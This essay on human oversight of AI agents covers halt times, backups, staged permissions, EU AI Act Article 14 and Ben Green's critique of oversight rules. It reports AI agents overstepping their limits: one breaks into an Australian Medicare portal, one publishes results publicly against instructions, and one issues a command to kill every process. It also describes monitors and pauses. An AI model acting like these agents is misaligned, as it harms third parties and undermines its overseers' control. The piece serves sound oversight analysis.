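OpenAI can now stop any experiment with its models in 35 seconds, but that time is counted from the order to stop. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that in September 2026 a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes that an agent in training was misbehaving, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff were unsure whether to stop it and ended it by hand two and a half hours later. A faster switch would have made little difference while they were still unsure whether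 to use it. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI already had a rule meant to prevent such indecision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. This is a sensible default because uncertainty leads to a pause. The September run appears to have continued for about two hours past that limit, so the rule alone was not enough.

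Even a team that keeps to the rule can leave an agent a lot of time. If an agent takes one action a second and the team uses the full hour, the agent takes

60 × 60 = 3,600 actions

before the stop order and at most 35 after it. Better detection and quicker decisions could prevent far more of these actions than a faster halt could.

### What a halt leaves behind

Stopping an agent prevents its next action but does not reverse the earlier ones, some of which may continue. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process around a model can keep running after Control Room has cut off the model's output. For example, if an agent has started an ordinary script that deletes old files, the script may go on deleting them.

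Other actions happen in an instant and can't be undone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better training method and, despite instructions to post results only to an internal chat, published them on the contest's public site. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but several contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries, and a series of later record-setting entries cited it. This did little harm because the post disclosed only a useful technique, but withdrawing it would have been just as ineffective if it had contained passwords or medical records.

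### The Medicare portal: detection, notification and repair

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, after failing to get non-public data from another government body. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament.

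| Event | Date in Australia | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |

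Detection took the longest. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. The agency's own systems did not detect it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would investigate why. By August it was too late for a halt to help, because the agent had retrieved the data almost two months earlier.

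Spacecraft teams rarely need to notify another organization of a fault, because the people who see it usually operate the spacecraft. In this incident, the company that ran the agent could not repair the portal, and the agency that could repair it did not know that anything was wrong. OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the incident, then emailed the agency at an address meant for tips from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 in the morning, and the agency found it about 36 hours later during a routine check of the inbox. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

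Repair had barely begun by then. Services Australia started to strengthen its systems on 14 September, while its staff were still checking that the vulnerability was real. Until it was fixed, anybody else who found it could have exploited it. The main practical problem with late notification is that it prolongs this risk, which would have been the same even if the agent had done no harm.

OpenAI maintains that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. In its first email, it also said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI later listed credentials among the things its models had retrieved. An agency that relied on the first email might have fixed the security hole without changing its passwords, so the repair depended on someone sending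 a correction.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry in October that it is better to inform people even with partial information. He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches. The correction about the credentials shows that partial information can mislead, but an email on 12 August with the same mistake would still have given the agency 29 more days to close the hole.

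### Backups, reversible actions and staged permissions

Safe mode is useful because a spacecraft that stops its activities can usually still be repaired. An AI agent's designers have to make sure in advance that people can undo its actions after it stops.

A **backup** is a copy of the data from before the damage, stored where the agent can't change it. Suppose a company makes one every hour, an agent starts to corrupt a database at 10:50, and an operator stops it at 11:20. The 11:00 backup already contains some of the damage, so the operator has to restore the one from 10:00. That loses every correct entry made in the 80 minutes since, unless the company can replay them from a log of individual changes. If instead nobody notices the damage for 54 days and the company keeps each backup for only 30, every copy it has will be corrupt.

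Designers can also replace permanent actions with reversible ones. Instead of deleting a file, an agent can move it to a holding folder for a month. The system can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and keep changes to a program in a separate copy until a person accepts them. None of this helps once someone outside has read confidential data or copied a public post, so actions that release information need a check beforehand.

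**Staged permissions** give an agent more power as people gain evidence about how it behaves. The agent might at first only read files, then edit a copy, then edit the real system, but still need a person's approval for payments and publication. OpenAI did something like this with the model that published its contest results. A few people inside the company used it under monitoring, and OpenAI paused their access when it saw unwanted behaviour. OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations with new safeguards. These caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI restored limited access.

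Limits on an agent's permissions matter when safeguards miss an action, as they did in one case. Some of the model's programs had frozen, and it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out and did nothing. If it had worked, the damage would have been limited to what the model's permissions allowed. OpenAI judged the incident to be of low severity.

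Requiring permission for each action can still miss a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows an agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session to ask the user whether to go on. This brings back Waymo's problem, because 1,000 agents that each ask for a minute of attention every ten minutes will also keep 100 people busy, and people who get that many requests may start approving them without much thought. OpenAI's first version was deliberately cautious, and the company has been tuning it to interrupt people less often.

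### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and some safety components of regulated products. The company that supplies such a system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

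- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

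These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 14 would probably not have governed either of the main cases above, even in Europe. Driverless cars come under separate vehicle law, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. Article 14's list is still a good description of what operators need. Its requirement that a system halt in a safe state is stricter than requiring an off switch, because a robotaxi can stop somewhere unsafe, such as in front of a fire engine.

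The list is less specific about whether people can do the job. It does not limit how many systems one person may supervise, set a minimum time for each decision, or require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. The duty to stay aware of automation bias looks particularly weak, since the students in the simulated space capsule knew that their aid could be wrong and many followed it anyway.

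### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. One of its two criticisms is that the policies assume abilities people mostly lack. Research suggests that people working with algorithms often can't tell good advice from bad, and may override good advice and accept bad advice.

The second criticism, which follows from the first, is that requiring oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable when people wrongly believe the oversight works. An agency can adopt a tool that it could not otherwise defend, because a person will check the results. When the tool harms somebody, the person who checked the results gets the blame, although the managers who bought the tool and the company that built it had much more influence over what happened. The commander of Mir was in a similar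 position after the collision in 1997.

Green wants to move the burden of proof to institutions. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case. Agencies could still rely on human oversight, but they would have to test it first.

I would not conclude from this, if I were a regulator, that the duties should go.

 

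Much of the research behind the first criticism concerns people judging whether an algorithm's advice about a particular person is right. Moving a stalled car or stopping an agent that has entered the wrong computer takes less of that kind of judgement. Without an overseer, there may also be nobody with the power to intervene when the automatic protection fails, as it did at OpenAI in September. The duties are worth keeping where an organisation can show that its overseers have the competence, time and authority to carry them out.

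An organisation can test its overseers' competence. It can plant known errors in a simulator or in copies of finished work and count how many the overseers catch. If they catch 30 out of 50, the organisation knows it needs another safeguard for the errors they miss, and it can find out whether training or a different display raises the number.

Time is mostly arithmetic. A reviewer who has to approve 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has

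480 / 200 = 2.4 minutes

for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, the reviewer can do 80, and the other 120 approvals mean very little. Whoever set the quota should answer for the errors among them.

Authority means that operators can stop the system without first having to persuade anyone, and that a reasonable false alarm does not count against them. The two and a half hours in September suggest that this has to be settled before an alert arrives. If an organisation can't provide these conditions, it should reduce what the system is allowed to do, because naming a supervisor will not make up for their absence.
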